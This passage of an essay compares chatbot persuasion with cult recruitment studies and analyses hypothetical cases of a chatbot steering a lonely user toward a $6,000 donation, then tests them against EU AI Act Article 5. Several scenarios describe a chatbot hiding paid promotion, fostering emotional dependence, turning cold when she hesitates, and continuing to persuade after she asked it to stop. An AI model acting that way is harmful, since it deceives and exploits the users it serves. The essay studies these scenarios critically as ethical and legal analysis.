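Some users, though, have nobody to compare impressions with. In Galanter's study, the people who joined differed from the late dropouts mainly in having weaker ties to people outside the group. If the same holds for chatbots, a user's isolation matters about equally whether or not the chatbot caused it. Recruiters had to separate guests from their friends for a weekend, which a chatbot would not need to do with a user who is already alone.

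The least secure step is the claim that a persuader with less control wins over fewer people, which holds only if control is what persuades them. The AI that outperformed champion debaters controlled only the text on a screen. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying many claims very quickly, which no recruiter at Boonville could have matched. A chatbot also costs almost nothing per conversation, does not tire and can return to a subject for months. Tailoring may matter less than people fear, since personal information added little in the 2025 experiments. But nobody has shown that facts or persistence can produce the kind of commitment that a few guests took away from a workshop. The workshops cannot settle this, because none tested recruiters who gave up control and used some other advantage.

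Workshop guests and chatbot users also differ before anyone tries to persuade them. The guests had accepted strangers' invitations to spend a weekend hearing about ideals. Most people open a chatbot for help with an email or some homework, so they should be harder to recruit. But guests could see that their hosts wanted something, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice has less reason to look for a motive. Even people who met their recruiters face to face could be unaware of who was recruiting them. According to *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, 18 percent of American members said they had not realised which church they were joining until after they had joined.

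### Applying the rates to 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot service has 100 million users and the company that runs it begins to promote a cause. The number of committed supporters two years later would be:

users × share as open to the cause as workshop guests × joining rate × retention rate

Barker's London figures can fill in the last two terms, but only if one assumes that:

- each account belongs to a different person;
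- every user is as open to the cause as someone who has volunteered for a workshop;
- months of conversation work exactly as well as the workshop did, so 10 percent join;
- the chatbot keeps 40 percent of those who join for two years, as the church did;
- nobody would have taken up the cause without the chatbot;
- users do not leave in protest when they learn what the company is doing, and no regulator stops it.

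The result is 100 million × 1 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 million people. But hardly anyone would accept the second assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Whom the users resemble | Share who become lasting members | Members among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop guests, all of them | 4% | 4,000,000 |
| Visitors to a church centre | Under 0.5% | Under 500,000 |
| Workshop guests, but only one user in 1,000 | 0.004% | 4,000 |
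| The British or American public in 1984 | About 0.0009% | About 900 |

The second row uses the rate for centre visitors in Iannaccone's summary of Barker. The one in 1,000 in the third row is a guess at the share of users who talk to the chatbot every day about their own lives and would take up a cause it recommended. The last row uses Sexton's figures of about 2,000 full-time members in the United States and 500-odd in Britain. With populations of roughly 236 million and 56 million, both countries had between eight and nine members per million people. The last row is surely too low as a forecast, because most of the public never met a recruiter, while a chatbot talks to all its users.

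The estimate depends mostly on the share of users who resemble workshop guests, which could change the result a thousandfold or more. A joining rate of 30 percent would only triple it. Retention could be anywhere from under 10 percent, as Levine's study suggests, to 80 percent if Barker missed many members who had moved abroad, so it could change the result about eightfold. Studies of religious recruitment provide evidence on joining and retention, but none measured anything like the share of users who resemble workshop guests. Only the company could estimate that share, using its own logs.

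Even in the third row, the cause would gain twice as many committed supporters as the church had full-time members in the United States in 1984, after years of lawsuits over its recruiting. The church could take in only as many guests as its members could feed and accompany. A company has no such limit, and one decision by its managers could affect every user on the same day. A correction could reach every user just as quickly, whereas a reform at the church's London centre would not have helped guests in California.

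Not all of the 4,000 would be victims, and many might understand exactly what they had joined and be glad of it. If the company misled them about who was behind the cause at the rate Barker found among American members, 18 percent, that would be 720 people. This figure would leave out anyone whose judgement was impaired and anyone who stayed only because leaving had become too hard.

### A gift after three months

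The number of supporters cannot show whether any one of them agreed freely. For example, a woman called Ana might move to a new city, talk to a chatbot every evening for three months, and then give $6,000 to a wetland restoration charity that the chatbot often praised. Molko gave the church the same amount about ten weeks after he met its recruiters.

One version of Ana's case raises no complaint. She was not deceived, because the company told her when she signed up that it had set the chatbot to recommend this charity, and everything the chatbot said about the charity was true. She could judge the recommendation for herself, since she was sleeping well, doing her job and seeing friends at weekends. She could also have stopped using the chatbot without much regret. In the second week she asked how it would try to persuade her, got a full answer and chose to carry on. She would never have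 given the money without the chatbot, but the same is true of people who give because a friend told them about a charity.

Now suppose the company never mentioned the arrangement and takes a share of each gift. The facts about wetlands are still true, but Ana has been misled about who is advising her, as Tracy Leal was, and has mistaken paid promotion for impartial advice. The law of undue influence fits this version well. Mosk cites California's definition, which includes using someone's trust to gain an unfair advantage over them. He also wrote that a non-religious organisation that deceived someone into coercive persuasion would face the same liability as the church.

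If Ana learned of the payments in the second month and still donated in the third, most of her complaint would disappear, provided her judgement was sound. If nobody at the company had chosen the charity and the chatbot favoured it because of an accident in training, nobody would have lied to her at first. But if the company noticed the bias and kept quiet, she would be relying on advice that the company knew was not neutral.

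Ana might instead receive the disclosure but talk to the chatbot until four most mornings and no longer be able to follow an argument to its end. She would have heard nothing false, but she might be unable to weigh what she had heard. If a friend shows her that the charity spends most of its income on fundraising, a useful test is whether she asks questions, changes the amount or at least explains why the spending doesn't matter. If she rejected the chatbot's other suggestions that week, that is also some evidence of judgement, as it was when Molko held back part of his savings, and the logs would record it. Enthusiasm alone doesn't show that her judgement is impaired, since people who have carefully weighed a cause can be enthusiastic too.

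In the next version, Ana is well rested but has no friends in the city, and the chatbot is the only thing she confides in. Giving it up would be painful, but that alone does not make her gift suspect, because she could refuse to give and keep talking as before. The gift becomes suspect if the chatbot also turns cold whenever she hesitates. She must then pay or lose her only confidant, and the company is using her attachment to raise money. She might still say that she chose freely. Leal, who sold flowers from seven in the morning until midnight on 19 of 20 consecutive days, called the physical harm "self-inflicted" because she was obeying the church's teaching on suffering. Mosk, who had to read the evidence in her favour, treated her remark as a sign of submission rather than consent.

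The hardest version changes only what Ana said at the start. The company is open, she is rested, and she has friends, but in the first week she tells the chatbot that she hates being worked on for donations and wants it to stop. It stops asking. Over the next eleven weeks, though, it keeps returning to wetlands through her childhood memories of a marsh, until she offers the money herself. She is delighted with the gift, but her delight may come from values she acquired during those weeks, and her refusal came before them. The company's product continued a process she had explicitly refused, so she has been wronged even though she is happy.

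Without such a message, any guess about what she would have said is unreliable. Many people would refuse if a patient friend offered to spend three months trying to interest them in opera, and some of them would be wrong to refuse. A refusal is more informative when the person objects to the method than when they only doubt that they would like the result.

Two other changes should not affect any of the four answers. The first is replacing the wetlands with a political party or church that the reader dislikes. A reader who then sees an acceptable gift as brainwashing is judging the cause. The second is reducing the gift from $6,000 to $20, which affects whether intervening is worthwhile but not whether Ana agreed.

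### Who may overrule a sincere donor

Suppose Ana's brother hears about the gift and says that a chatbot manufactured her love of wetlands. He may be right in the version where she asked the chatbot to stop. But he can say the same in the first version, where nothing went wrong, and he will take her protests as further symptoms. Deprogrammers used that reasoning when they abducted converts, and they eventually applied it to a campaigner against the death penalty. Chatbots could make this accusation much easier to make. Few people ever joined a new religious movement, but once most people consult chatbots, someone can attribute almost any opinion to one. An official could use that claim to ignore a petition, and a family could use it to take control of a relative's savings.

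Overruling people can also strengthen the commitment it is meant to remove. Barker writes that when parents had their children kidnapped from a movement, the children often returned to it "more fanatical than before" and less likely to have a relationship with the parents they no longer trusted. By her figures, most of those children would probably have left on their own. The effects of single AI conversations also fade, so when a decision can be undone, waiting is often better than overruling the person.

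Ana may be least likely to complain while the influence is working, so it is risky to wait until she does. A better approach is to act against the persuader and leave her own choices alone. A court or regulator could make the company disclose the payments and let her cancel the gift, as Japan's donation law lets some donors do, without declaring her incapable. If she then spent a month away from the chatbot, knowing about the payments, and gave the money again, her brother would have very little left to argue. Mistakes would also do less harm, since it is less serious for a company to lose some business over an unnecessary disclosure than for a woman to lose control of her life because a court wrongly found her incompetent.

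### The test in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes this approach to manipulation by AI. It bans certain uses of AI, and its penalties apply to the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it interprets the bans. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

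The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions. All of them must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
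3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

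The condition about technique is broader than its wording suggests. It covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, which is close to what parents alleged about the workshops. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that it also covers influence nobody intended. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because manipulation earns it good ratings from people during training. A chatbot that came to favour Ana's charity by accident could therefore fall under the ban. Incidental false statements may not count if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health and elections.

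The condition about decisions resembles Delgado's argument that consent needs both knowledge and capacity. For the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and the AI's possible effects on one's own behaviour, and few users could claim to know those effects. The requirement that the person "would not have otherwise taken" the decision does little to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since all successful persuasion meets it. The Commission distinguishes the two mainly by openness. A lawful persuader explains the system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable, as when a language course uses one openly and the learner agrees.

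Authorities normally ask whether a technique would impair the average person in the group it reaches. A company could therefore use the low-yield argument as a defence and point out that 24 users in 25 were unmoved, much as the American Psychological Association pointed to the guests who went home in its Molko brief. The Commission's guidelines weaken this defence in two ways. According to a footnote, the average consumer in EU law is not a statistical test, so nobody has to prove that a given percentage succumbed. And where the manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may look at its effect on a particular individual. The second point is especially important for chatbots, because a three-month conversation reaches only one person.

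| Version of Ana's gift | Which of the four questions goes against the company | Probable position under Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | None | Lawful persuasion |
| Hidden payments | Was she deceived? | A deceptive technique, but banned only if the loss is significant harm |
| Talking until four each morning | Could she judge? | Banned if a manipulative technique kept her up and harm followed; not if the cause lay elsewhere and the company could not have foreseen it |
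| Coldness when she hesitates | Could she refuse at bearable cost? | Probably manipulative, and emotional dependence can itself be part of the harm |
| Ignored her request to stop | Would she have accepted the process? | No separate test, though ignoring a refusal is evidence of manipulation |

Article 5 has no specific test for how hard it is to leave. The Commission comes closest when it discusses AI companions, which people use for company or affection. It gives the example of a companion that harms users psychologically by making them emotionally dependent and encouraging addiction-like behaviour, but it does not object to one that is merely appealing. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social and economic situation. The Commission says loneliness does not count as such a situation, because anyone may be lonely, but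 exploiting it may still break the ban on manipulation.

The larger gap between Article 5 and the four questions is that Article 5's ban requires harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. It is not banned, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The smokers may never have agreed to the technique, and some might have refused it. Singer's task force would have called this caretaker influence and objected to its use on a capable adult. Article 5 leaves most cases of manipulation for a person's own good to other laws.

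Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authorities, so Ana's brother could complain even if she is content. If the authority ruled in his favour, Ana would keep her money and her freedom to give it away, though she might lose a chatbot she likes. The authority would have to decide whether giving $6,000 to a wetland significantly harmed her, even though she wanted to give it. It could avoid judging the cause by considering only how much she could afford to lose, since her savings shrink by the same amount whether the money goes to a wetland or a religious leader.
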